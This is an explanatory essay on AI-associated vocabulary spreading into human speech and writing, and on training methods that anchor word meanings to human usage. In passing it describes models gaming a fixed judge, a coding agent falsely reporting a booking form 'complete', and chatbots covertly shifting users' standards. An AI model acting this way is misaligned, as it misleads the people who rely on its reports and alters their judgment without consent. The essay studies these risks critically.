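These words have become far more common in writing. *How Large Language Models Are Changing MOOC Essay Answers* (Leppänen, Aunimo and colleagues, 2025) compared essays that students wrote for a free online course before ChatGPT with essays from at least a year after its release. "Delve" and "foster" became more than ten times as common, and the average essay became about 50% longer. But students could paste in a chatbot's text, so the essays may show little about their own vocabulary.

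Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, studied unscripted speech from 17 conversational podcasts, mostly about science and technology. They gathered 1,326 episodes totaling 22.1 million words, with the same number of episodes from each podcast before and after 2022. Their list of 34 AI-associated words came from earlier research on words that had surged since ChatGPT's release, and 20 of them occurred in the podcasts. For comparison, they tracked 87 synonyms, such as "explore" and "examine" for "delve".

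On a weighted average, the AI-associated words became about 23% more common and the synonyms about 3%, though the second increase could be chance. Among individual words, "surpass" more than doubled, while "realm" and "crucial" clearly declined. "Delve" rose by 47%, but only from about 31 uses to about 50, which could also be chance. "Align" was one of five words with a clear increase, but Anderson and colleagues note that people may simply have been talking more about aligning AI with human values.

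Equal numbers of episodes also contained unequal numbers of words. Lex Fridman's podcast supplied about 21% of the words in the earlier period and 31% in the later one. If Fridman and his guests already favoured these words, the average would have risen even if no speaker had started using them more often.

Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, used written news to build a word list for each language. Juzek had GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, continue the first halves of up to 100,000 news sentences from 2020 and 2021, then ranked words by how much more often they appeared in the model's continuations than in the original second halves. In English, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the continuations and 16 of the original second halves. Verbs with similar meanings made the lists in 24 of the 34 languages.

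The top 20 AI-associated words in each language were on average 15.1% more common in news from 2023–2024 than in news from 2020–2021. Comparison words, which the model and people had used about equally often, became 4.5% less common. The AI-associated words rose in 26 languages and fell in eight, with changes ranging from +88.9% in Romanian to −33.2% in Persian. In English, they rose by 25.5%. For the top 50 words, the average increase was only 9.9%. The mix of news websites also varies by year, and the data do not record each sentence's source, so some of the changes may reflect different websites rather than different writing.

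### Did people change, and was AI the cause?

These increases could have other explanations. AI may have written some of the text, some words may already have been growing more common, and people pick up words from one another whether or not a chatbot used them first. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, address these problems with a much larger collection of podcasts, which extends to April 2026 in the latest version.

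| Problem | Anderson and colleagues | Juzek | Yakura and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrote the text | Use unscripted speech, though some adverts and prepared questions remain | Does not exclude AI-written news | Use a trained classifier to select spontaneous speech from 824,634 episodes |
| Words were already rising | Compare them with synonyms, without modelling earlier trends | Compares them with neutral words, and follows some words back to 2012 in ten languages | Estimate how each word would have continued, and test false release dates |
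| People copy one another | Cannot separate this from direct AI influence | Cannot separate this from direct AI influence | Show in an experiment that people copy a chatbot, but not how much of the podcast trend this explains |

AI-written text is a serious problem for any study of documents. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026) estimates that by 2026 more than 15% of motions in the UK parliament and 9% in the Swedish parliament contained at least one AI-generated paragraph. Juzek's news figures may draw on a good deal of such text.

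Earlier trends explain less of the increase. In the ten languages with longer records, words for care, emphasis and importance rose slowly, if at all, before 2022 and faster afterwards. To estimate how often a word would have been used without ChatGPT, Yakura and colleagues combined words that ChatGPT neither favoured nor avoided, chosen so that their combined use had tracked that word's use before the release. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was about 44% above this estimate 13 to 18 months after the release. The result barely changed when they removed the podcasts that used "delve" most, so a few podcasts can't account for the rise. They also repeated the analysis for the 36 words ChatGPT favoured most, treating each of 28 earlier dates as the release date, and found no increase on average.

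In a test of direct copying, 496 people played a picture game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the participants described new pictures for an imagined human partner. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Chatbots can therefore change people's word choices directly, at least for a few minutes. Podcasters might still have learned "delve" from colleagues, so the word could have spread from ChatGPT to people who never used it.

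The rise of "delve" also reversed. In the last six months of the data, its use was 15% below the estimate in science and technology podcasts and 35% below it in a general sample. *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic* (2026) describes a possible cycle in which a word spreads, people recognise it as a mark of AI, and then start to avoid it. Changes in the models may also have contributed, since *Beyond Via* (2026) reports that newer models have stopped using "delve" and "intricate". A fixed list of AI words would therefore miss the influence of later models.

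People can avoid only what they notice. They can easily spot "delve", but they are less likely to notice that a summary is forty words longer than one they would once have called "brief". Even in the picture game, where the chatbot's word choices were sometimes odd, only 15 of the 496 participants noticed a pattern.

### Frequency and meaning

None of these studies measured whether a word's meaning had changed. People can use a word more or less often without changing what they apply it to, and the reverse is also possible. If the administrator's office starts to summarise every document, "brief" will appear more often even though what counts as brief stays the same. Her cut-off for "brief" could also rise from sixty words to a hundred as the summaries lengthen, while she may use the word as often as before. A person who switches from "cup" to "mug" may still have the same object in mind.

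Linguists disagree about how closely frequency and meaning are linked. According to *Beyond frequency measures* (2026), researchers proposed statistical laws of meaning change in 2016, and others argued in 2017 that these laws might be artefacts of the method. The paper also describes a 2022 study that found changes in frequency without matching changes in meaning.

Miletić and Falk (2026), in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, come closest to measuring meaning. They studied more than 37,000 papers on language technology, from 2020–2022 and from mid-2023 to the end of 2024. They represented each word as a point and placed words used in similar contexts near one another. If a word's 100 nearest neighbours move closer to it, the word now appears in a narrower range of contexts.

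"Ensure" narrowed in meaning, with later uses more often referring to guaranteeing the quality of something, such as a set of annotations. "Utilize" broadened slightly, from using something to its fullest potential towards simply using it. For both words, the mix of senses shifted without one sense fully replacing another. Of the examples of "utilize" grouped under the older sense, 60% came from the earlier period, while 56% of those grouped under the newer sense came from the later one.

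To see whether AI was responsible, Miletić and Falk had GPT-3.5 polish 3,000 older passages. The everyday words it added or removed overlapped with those that had become more or less common in the real papers. This links the change in style to language models, but the test measures how often words are used, not what they mean. The later papers also include AI-edited text, so if chatbots routinely replace "use" with "utilize", "utilize" will appear in broader contexts even if no researcher understands it differently.

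No published study appears to have tested whether "brief", "safe", "helpful" or similar words have changed meaning in public language since 2022. There is some evidence on how often evaluative words occur. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) lists adjectives that AI overuses in feedback on research papers, including "commendable", "notable" and "credible". If AI reviews call ordinary work commendable, readers may come to treat the word as faint praise, but the list doesn't measure how readers interpret it.

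The usual tools might miss such a change anyway because they rely on neighbouring words, and those in "a brief summary of the report" are the same whether the summary runs to fifty words or a hundred. A change of topic could also look like drift. *DHPLT* (2026), a multilingual collection of dated web text that includes a period from 2024 onwards, shows a shift in "remote" when the pandemic made people write about remote work. "Safe" could shift in the same way as people write more about AI safety.

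A better test would record both the word and the thing it describes. Researchers could collect documents with a section headed "brief summary" and compare the length of those sections before and after 2022, adjusting for document length. They would still have to establish whether people or AI systems wrote the later documents.

### Recursive semantic normalization

Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026), in *Technohybridism*, set out what it would take to show that AI text is changing meanings. They use the term "recursive semantic normalization" for a process in which people adopt machine-generated wording, keep using it, and so change the language that later speakers and models learn from. Exposure to the wording is not enough. The change due to machines is the difference between the language people use and the language they would have used without machine-generated text.

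The framework orders the evidence from changes that are easy to detect to changes that matter more for meaning. The examples for "brief" are invented.

| Level | What might happen to "brief" | Evidence so far, according to Liapis and Panagopoulos |
|---|---|---|
| Words and their frequency | People use it more often | Substantial |
| Set phrases and templates | Reports all open with "a brief overview" | Emerging |
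| Framing and argument | Writers present brevity as a sign of missing detail | Experiments within single sessions |
| Concepts and inferences | A hundred words comes to count as brief | None yet |

They also found no systematic evidence that a new usage has become a norm that editors enforce, readers expect, or a style guide requires.

Liapis and Panagopoulos concede that a shift in word frequency "is not, by itself, a change in meaning". They treat the frequency studies as evidence that people adopt and keep AI wording. Deeper changes would require this adoption, but it does not show that any have happened. They write that the process would be real but shallow if only word frequency changed.

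Their "none yet" for concepts is roughly right, though Miletić and Falk's results for "ensure" and "utilize" belong somewhere near that level. The entry holds for what people count as brief or safe. The framework also identifies a blind spot. If people take wording from AI that they would have used anyway, more of the language passes through machines but the language itself doesn't change, so only a record of where the wording came from would reveal this.

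### When everyone's usage moves

Suppose the usual meaning of "brief" shifted as the administrator's has, so that 40% of people would have called a hundred-word summary brief in 2021 and 95% would ten years later. A model trained on the later text would learn the later meaning. A developer who tested it against current speakers would find almost perfect agreement, but a comparison with records from 2021 would show the gap. Even the colleague who has never used a chatbot, and who would once have noticed the administrator's long summaries, might no longer find them odd.

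A change in public language would also affect the people who grade future models. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, asked people, most of them in Africa, to choose between two abstracts of the same research, one of which contained more of the words that Meta's Llama model had come to favour after its later training. They chose that abstract 52.4% of the time. The preference is slight, but training can amplify slight preferences across many comparisons. If the resulting model makes the words more familiar, the next graders might like them more or, as the decline of "delve" suggests, less.

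Grading standards can change more directly if AI does the grading. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) examined about 9,000 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, each with one review that detection software classed as human and one that it classed as AI-generated. The AI reviews scored the papers a point higher on average and gave less weight to clarity and significance. The software may have mislabelled some reviews. About a fifth of all the conference's reviews appeared to be AI-generated, although its rules forbade this. A developer who used the scores as human judgments would import the AI's standard even if no person had changed theirs.

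Yakura and colleagues conclude that human language can no longer serve as an independent anchor for AI training. Their evidence supports a weaker version of that claim for word choice, because the effect was concentrated in a small set of words, some of which later became less common. Nobody has yet measured whether the meanings of words like "brief" and "safe" have changed.

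## Ways to hold word meanings to human usage

In anchoring, developers keep a record of how people used a word at some date and train a system to stay close to it, even if public language is changing. The record can be an earlier version of the model, a collection of human sentences, a partner that never learns or a written definition. Most of the experiments use translation and picture games, where drift is easy to produce and measure. They don't test "brief" or other words that express a standard, so applying their results to such words takes some inference.

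### A penalty for moving away from a reference model

One common method subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the model's outputs move away from those of a reference model, usually a frozen copy made before reward training began. Training then tries to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β D_KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here x is the request, y the output, r the reward, π the model in training and π_ref the reference model. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the trained model's outputs. It is zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows as the trained model produces outputs the reference model would rarely produce. β sets how heavily this divergence is penalized.

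This penalty restrains wording more than meaning, as the invented figures for "brief" illustrate. In session 1, the system wrote summaries in the three length bands 70%, 25% and 5% of the time. By session 50, the shares were 10%, 60% and 30%, a divergence of 0.87. The divergence for whole summaries is this figure plus the average divergence in wording among summaries of the same length. If the wording changes slightly, by 0.05 per word, a hundred-word summary adds 5. The penalty is therefore almost six times as large for a small change of style as for a large change in what "brief" makes the system do.

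Raising β helps, but only gradually as it increases. The ideal solution multiplies each output's probability under the reference model by e^(r/β), then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. The session 50 figures would result if medium summaries earned about 2.8β more reward than short ones and long summaries about 3.7β more. With the same rewards, doubling β would leave 34% of summaries under 60 words, and quadrupling it would leave 52%, still short of the original 70%. The stronger penalty would also limit whatever useful behavior the model could learn from the reward.

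When the system is the speaker, the reference model's usefulness depends heavily on whether it is given the picture. If it is, it assigns "punk" a low probability as a word for a child, and the system incurs a large penalty for using it. A reference model given only the text assigns a high probability to any fluent sentence, true or false. Neither kind can detect when the system and its listener share a private meaning for a sentence like "Mike has a hat", because a person could have written that sentence about the same picture.

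Lazaridou and colleagues added a KL penalty to the speaker whose grammar had collapsed. The average log-probability of its messages as English improved from −442 to −11.75, and people chose the right picture 69% of the time, up from 62%. But they had chosen correctly 78% of the time with the speaker that learned only from captions. The penalised speaker could also produce fluent but wrong descriptions, such as "mike is sitting on the tent" for a picture where another speaker correctly said he was on the ground.

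The penalty also preserves the reference model's existing errors. When asked to be concise in the basket game, GPT-5.2 did not write short descriptions even in the first round. A penalty that kept the model close to that behaviour would keep its interpretation of "concise" stable but would not bring it closer to a person's.

### Does less drift mean less reward?

Sullivan and Koller prove that any fixed limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model could reach. The best possible model puts all its probability on the most likely answer to each question. A model within the limit must leave some probability on other answers, so a looser limit always allows a slightly higher reward. They conclude that developers may have to accept stranger reasoning to train more capable models.

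The proof supports a narrower conclusion. Its measure of drift averages over everything people might write, including their mistakes. As the probability that a model makes those mistakes approaches zero, its measured drift grows without limit, even if every word in its reasoning keeps its ordinary meaning. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the change could lie entirely in the answers. They reply that if a model writes ordinary human reasoning and then gives the right answer to a problem people usually get wrong, it must be using that reasoning in a new sense. That may hold for some very hard problems, but the theorem does not show how much a practical limit on drift would reduce reward, and they have not yet tested this.

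There is some evidence that constraining a model's language can reduce its performance. Sullivan and Koller cite DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which switched between English and Chinese as it reasoned. A penalty for mixing languages made its reasoning easier to read but lowered its performance. In the translation game, however, the right constraints improved both the language and the task score.

### Checking the English and checking the meaning

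Lee and colleagues added two terms to the first network's reward. The first was the log-probability of its English message under a separate language model, which favoured plausible English. The second came from a model trained to match pictures with captions and favoured messages that fitted the picture. It is a form of grounding, or tying words to something outside the text. The table gives the BLEU scores.

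| Training of the first network | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the German translation only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Also rewarded for fitting the picture | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Also rewarded for plausible English, judged by a model trained on Wikipedia | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Both of these extra rewards | 23.65 | 27.87 |
| Also rewarded for plausible English, judged by a model trained on captions | 25.05 | 27.66 |
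| The caption-trained judge and the picture | 26.24 | 27.86 |
| No further training | 27.18 | 22.37 |

The language model accounted for most of the recovery, raising the English score by about 9 points. Adding the pictures raised it by another 2. Pictures alone did little, partly because BLEU penalises paraphrase. The 2-point gain is about the size of the variation between training runs, but a paired test on the individual messages also found a difference. A language model trained on captions did better without pictures than the Wikipedia model did with them, so the choice of human text mattered at least as much as the pictures.

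BLEU understates how much the pictures contributed to meaning. With the Wikipedia language model alone, the messages looked slightly more like ordinary English than they did when pictures were added, but they were further from the human captions. The language model favoured common words and filled the messages with quotation marks, which are frequent in Wikipedia but rare in captions. It also made the network drop adjectives. On the transcripts of talks, the network reproduced 32% of the human adjectives with no constraint, 21% with the language model alone and 33% with both constraints. In the caption about an old man in a black jacket, the network left out "black" with the language model alone but included it with both constraints. Lee and colleagues still saw a few swapped words like "punk" with the language model alone, but none when they added the pictures.

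"Brief" is also an adjective, but a photograph can't show whether a summary is brief. The closest equivalent would be a separate model, trained on summaries that people had labelled at a known date, which would reward the system when those people would have called its summary brief. Length is easy to measure, but a check on "safe" or "helpful" would rest entirely on human judgments and be only as stable as the standards behind them.

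The extra constraints made the German better. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns the best model that could exist, while training has to find a good one by trial and error. Lee and colleagues suggest that the constraints helped by leaving fewer possible languages to search through. A network that translated directly from French to German, without relaying the message through English, still scored higher, at 30.73.

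### Freezing one of the partners

The surest way to stop a speaker's language from drifting is to stop training the speaker. In the translation game, this kept the English score at 27.18 but limited the German score to 22.37, about 5.5 points below the best result with the Wikipedia model and pictures. Only the second network was still learning, so it could adapt to the first network's mistakes but not reduce them.

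Freezing a chatbot would not keep the administrator's own usage from drifting. In the button game, when the machine stops learning, only the person adapts.

Developers can instead freeze the listener and let the speaker learn. Lazaridou and colleagues trained four speakers with the listener they had trained on well-chosen human captions, a listener that had predicted people's success fairly well. They compared these speakers with others of the same design whose listeners had learned alongside them.

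| How the speaker learned | People's success after training with a learning listener | People's success after training with the frozen listener | Frozen listener's own success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward changed all its language, with a KL penalty | 69% | 75% | 81% |
| From reward and captions together | 71% | 68% | 80% |
| Reward chose among its captions | 81% | 86% | 93% |
| By choosing captions it predicted a listener would understand | 86% | 87% | 88% |

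After training with the frozen listener, three of the speakers became easier for people to understand and one became slightly harder. The benefit is uncertain because the gains of 5 and 6 points are each just under two standard errors, assuming each figure is based on 400 human choices.

The last column shows a further problem. Before training against the frozen listener, the second and third kinds of speaker succeeded equally often with it and with people, at 71% and 81% respectively. After training, they did 12 and 7 points better with the listener than with people. They had apparently learned things that worked on this listener but not on humans. A fixed judge of "brief" could fail in the same way. Its standard would not change, but the system could learn to write long summaries that the judge wrongly accepts. To detect this, developers would need people, or a second judge not used in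 training, to check some of the outputs.

### Continuing to train on human examples

Another approach lets both partners learn while the speaker keeps practising on human sentences. Each training step minimises

L = L_task + α L_human,

where L_task measures failure at the task, L_human measures how badly the model predicts the human sentences, and α sets the weight of the human examples. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, tested this in their own version of the translation game. With no remedy, the German score rose by 11.3 points and the English score fell by 10.2. Capping the length of the messages reduced the English loss to 6.0 points but did not stop it.

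With a low weight on human sentences (α = 0.1), the German score rose by 11.8 points, but the English still drifted. Weights of 1 and 5 stopped the drift, but gave German scores 0.9 and 3.6 points lower, respectively, than the best alternative method.

Even the heavier weights may only postpone the problem. In a follow-up, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) trained for longer, and the English score collapsed suddenly after about 150,000 steps. The collapse recurred when they repeated the training, and a larger α only delayed it. At first, the changes that would improve performance on the task and those that would improve the fit to human sentences were unrelated, but they began to conflict at about the moment the English collapsed. Lu and colleagues suspect the cause was a mismatch between the human sentences, which came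 from talks, and the task, which used picture captions. The timing fits that explanation but does not prove it.

More human data also does not guarantee that people will understand a system's messages. In the picture game, Lazaridou and colleagues trained two speakers and gave captions ten times as much weight for one as for the other. The speaker with the higher caption weight produced more fluent messages that fitted the pictures better, but people succeeded 69% of the time with it, compared with 71% with the other speaker. The captions taught the speaker to describe a picture accurately, but the game required it to tell two pictures apart.

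### Seeded iterated learning

The method that Lu and colleagues developed uses a chain of learners, the same process that causes drift in other experiments. It starts with a speaker and listener that already know English, called the students, and repeats these steps:

1. Copy the students to make a pair of teachers.
2. Train the teachers together on the task for a limited time.
3. Have the teacher speaker write its most likely message for each of many examples.
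4. Train the student speaker to imitate those messages, again for a limited time.
5. Train the student listener to understand the student speaker, whose language stays fixed during this step.
6. Make new teachers from the improved students.

The short imitation stage filters out some of the drift. A student with little time to learn picks up the teacher's regular habits more easily than its oddities, so it still inherits much of the useful progress. Lu and colleagues checked this by measuring how probable the messages were as English. In most rounds, the student's messages were more probable than its teacher's.

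The German score rose by 12.6 points, more than it did without any remedy, while the English score stayed at its starting level. In a simpler game with 3,125 objects and a small artificial language, the method also beat continued training on human examples, both at the task and at keeping the original words. Training the teachers too briefly in each stage disrupted their progress through constant imitation, while training them too long let them drift before the students copied them.

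Chains tend to move towards the biases of their learners. The students here start with a bias towards the English they already know, so the chain preserves it. That would not help the administrator if a model's bias about "brief" differed from hers, because the filter would treat the model's usual reading as the regular one. The results fit this concern: over training, the messages became 11% more probable as English by Lu and colleagues' measure, but their accuracy in identifying the right picture among 20 stayed about the same. The speaker's use of rare words also still drifted.

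The protection also lasted only while the method was in use. When Lu and colleagues switched back to ordinary task training after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps, the English score began to fall sharply while the German score kept rising. A developer who used the method on one version of a chatbot would have to use it on the next one too.

### Where the human data enters

Seeded iterated learning uses human sentences only to create the first students. Lu and colleagues later found that the method made the speaker worse at predicting how people would translate the captions, so they combined it with continued training on human data. The teachers learned from the task and human sentences together, while the students still only imitated the teachers. The combination matched the other methods on German, ended with the highest English score and avoided the late collapse. It predicted human translations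 better than seeded learning alone, but not as well as continued training alone.

Lu and colleagues also tried a simpler combination, mixing human sentences directly into the messages that the students imitated. This was unstable and depended heavily on the proportion of human sentences. Even the best mixture did worse than giving the human data to the teachers. They suggest that two styles in one set of examples make it harder for the student to pick out regular patterns.

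This matters for longer chains, in which each new model trains partly on text from the previous one. The result suggests that developers who add human text to stop such a chain from drifting need to choose the amount carefully. The evidence comes from small translation networks, so the best place for human data could be different in a large language model.

The case of a person and an AI taking turns with the word "brief" shows what human examples can do in principle. Suppose some of the examples now come from a stored collection, written at the start by people who used the strict meaning of "brief", under 60 words. The table shows the meaning each side settles on.

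| Source of the examples | AI uses the strict reading | Person uses the strict reading |
|---|---|---|
| Only each other | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| A quarter of the AI's come from the collection | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Half of the AI's come from the collection | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| All of the AI's come from the collection | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| A quarter of the person's come from the collection | 0.56 | 0.73 |

The second row replaces p in the AI's equation with 0.25 + 0.75p, because a quarter of the AI's examples now come from someone who certainly holds the strict reading. The person's figure also rises, even though she never sees the collection, because the AI's summaries give her more short examples.

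Even if all its examples come from strict users, the AI reaches only 0.72, because it sees one example at a time and its own bias towards the loose reading still affects the result. More examples per turn would bring it closer to the collection. The last row shows that reminding the person also works. When a quarter of the summaries she learns from are old ones labelled "brief", her figure is 0.73, slightly higher than when half of the AI's examples come from the collection.

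If the collection reflected the person's actual starting usage, which was strict only 80% of the time, a quarter share would raise the figures to just 0.54 and 0.66. If the AI stopped using the collection, both figures would return almost to their unanchored levels within two exchanges, much as the English did when Lu and colleagues stopped seeded learning.

### One listener, many tasks

Jacob and colleagues' remedy needed no further human data. They trained one executor with several instructors, each playing a version of the strategy game with different rules. For instance, cavalry might do extra damage to swordmen in one version, and dragons might be immune to archers in another. A misreading that helps in one version can lose games in another, so the easiest solution for the shared executor is to keep the words' original meanings.

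The shared executor won 60.7% of games with an instructor that only imitated people, while the executor trained on one version won 48.4%. With instructors from three versions that neither executor had trained on, the shared executor won 88.3%, 72.9% and 87.3% of games, and the other executor won 74.8%, 57.5% and 73.2%.

Much of that advantage may come from extra practice. Each executor played the same number of games per version, so the shared executor, with three versions, played three times as many. When Jacob and colleagues gave the single-version executor three times the training, it won 59.2% of games with the human-imitating instructor, only 1.5 points behind the shared executor. With the three unfamiliar instructors, the shared executor's lead shrank to between 2 and 4 points. Variety still seems to help when the total number of games is equal, but less than the original comparison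 suggests.

Variety can also reduce performance somewhat. In one version of the game, the executor specialised in that version won 82.2% of games with its own instructor, while a shared executor won 79.4%. When both were trained three times as long, the gap widened, with the specialised executor winning 91.4% and the shared one 83.5%.

For "brief", the equivalent would be to train a model on requests from people who are worse off when a summary is too long. Someone reading on a phone before a meeting would notice an extra paragraph that the administrator might accept. Adding users who all tolerate long summaries would increase the number of tasks without keeping the model's use of "brief" close to human usage.

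### Writing the meaning down

Developers also write down how their models should behave. Anthropic guides its models with a set of principles it calls a constitution, and OpenAI publishes the Model Spec. 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report, compares the two approaches and notes that such documents make the values behind a model more visible.

In *An updated Model Spec*, published on October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised its document around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. Some of the definitions apply directly to feedback terms. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about what the model does and what it is uncertain about, and care includes doing work that people can rely on. By that standard, a coding agent shouldn't call a half-finished booking form "complete",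 however well users rate the claim and whatever the administrator has come to accept.

But the words in a definition can drift too. Someone still has to decide whether a form that fails one test in twenty counts as work people can rely on. In an earlier explanation, OpenAI wrote that the Spec's preamble should help resolve ambiguity in applying it. A preamble can explain a rule's purpose, but its language is too general to show whether a cut-off should be sixty words or a hundred.

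Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the update also removed most of the rules about style. This leaves more to the model's judgment of what a person wants. Under a new subsection, the model should use conversations, memories and other context to work out people's intentions and preferences. This could help the administrator, whose chatbot might remember that she needs the budget figures, but it could also reinforce drift. If the memory contains forty long summaries that she accepted without complaint, the model may take them as evidence of what she means by "brief". If the memory also kept her first few requests and the summaries she was happy with then, the model could at least compare the two standards.

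Examples can specify a word's meaning better than a general definition, especially if they fall near the boundary. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, criticises many of the new examples because several considerations point to the same answer, so readers don't learn from them what to do in difficult cases. A pair of summaries at twenty and two thousand words has the same problem as a guide to "brief", and a pair at fifty and a hundred words, for the same committee paper, would be much more informative.

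A published definition also has to change what the model does. OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully follow the updated Spec, and that it is exploring new training methods. In experiments on model judges, reversing the meaning of a written criterion often left the judge's verdict unchanged. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) write in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that developers have little independent guidance on writing model specs, and they list eight open problems.

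The clearest benefit of a written definition is that people can compare versions. Mowshowitz reviewed the new Spec by looking at what had changed since the previous version. Under the Spec, the company that builds the administrator's committee software can also give the model its own instructions, within OpenAI's boundaries. The company could define a brief summary as one under 60 words, which a simple program could check. That would fix the meaning of "brief" much more firmly than any statement of values, but the method would work only for qualities that a program can measure.

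### Limiting the system's influence

All these methods act on the system's language. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose a limit on how far a system may change the person. They compare her preferences at each time t under the system's way of acting, π, with what they would have been under a baseline, π₀. The difference is

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t]),

where θ_t stands for her preferences and d is a measure of distance. The system must keep the sum of Δ(t) over the whole period below a budget B, and must keep each Δ(t) below a cap δ_max.

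The same limits could apply to the administrator's use of a word. Suppose θ_t is the chance that she calls a medium-length summary "brief". It rises from 0.40 to 0.95 over fifty sessions, but without the chatbot it would have risen to 0.60 because the committee's work became more technical. The system's influence by session 50 is 0.35, which would exceed a cap of 0.10. Researchers can't observe her standard directly, but Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing what people do in a fixed situation. For "brief", she could label the same set of summaries at intervals.

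The cap is meant to limit the speed of change, but it limits the size of the gap at any moment. With a cap of 0.10, a system could shift her standard by 0.09 overnight and comply. To limit speed, the rule would have to restrict how much Δ changes from one session to the next. The budget counts a lasting change again in every session, so a gap of 0.05 that persists for fifty sessions uses 2.5 of the budget, as much as a gap of 0.5 that lasts for five. Even a small lasting change that she welcomed would eventually exceed any fixed budget.

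Averages can also hide influence on a small group of users. If a chatbot moved the standards of 2% of its users by 0.5 each, the average across all users would move by only 0.01. The targeted behaviour in Williams and colleagues' therapy conversations makes this a realistic concern, so the limit would need to apply to individuals or small groups.

Kanwal and Tran also require that the person still endorse the whole course of events when she looks back from the end. A chatbot that had loosened her sense of "brief" might pass this test, because she would judge the new summaries by her new standard. Another condition is that the system not increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape her preferences. This would rule out falsely claiming that a booking was complete, if the claim changed what she wanted. The proposal is a mathematical sketch that has not yet been tested in experiments, and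 it leaves the baseline, the distance measure and the size of each limit for others to choose.

### Whose usage, and how old?

Any anchor gives special authority to the people who produced it and the period it comes from. In the translation experiments, anchoring to Wikipedia filled picture captions with quotation marks because the two kinds of text were a poor match. The consequences could be more serious for words such as "safe". A record from one group of raters might leave out risks that mainly affect other people, and training would then make the omission permanent. Old records can also predate hazards that people now recognise.

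Kanwal and Tran accept a version of this objection. They write that comparing a system's effects with those of no intervention is a reasonable way to limit manipulation, but not enough when people's existing preferences reflect discrimination, addiction or violence. Preserving those preferences could allow the harm to continue.

An anchor can also hinder a change that the user wants, because it pulls the AI towards the old usage just as strongly when she chose to leave that usage as when she drifted from it. Suppose the administrator decides, for good reasons, that a hundred words is usually right, and comes to favour the strict reading only 20% of the time before she sees an example. Without an anchor, the AI in the illustration would settle on the strict reading 26% of the time. With a quarter of its examples from the old collection, it would do so 41% of the time, and she would more often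 get summaries that are too short for her.

This is a good reason to let people replace a record, but not to do without one. As with grading standards, the administrator could keep the old examples for comparison without training on them. Her explicit instruction should outweigh the length of the summaries she happened to accept. For a word like "safe", where a mistake can hurt people other than the user, a developer would need wider agreement before loosening the definition.

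Much recent text may come from AI, so a developer who used new web text to update a record of what people mean by "brief" could introduce the drift that the record was supposed to prevent. The developer could instead ask people to write and label new examples under supervision, but this would be slower and more expensive. The labels would also reflect what those people had already learned from using chatbots, so the older record would still be worth keeping.
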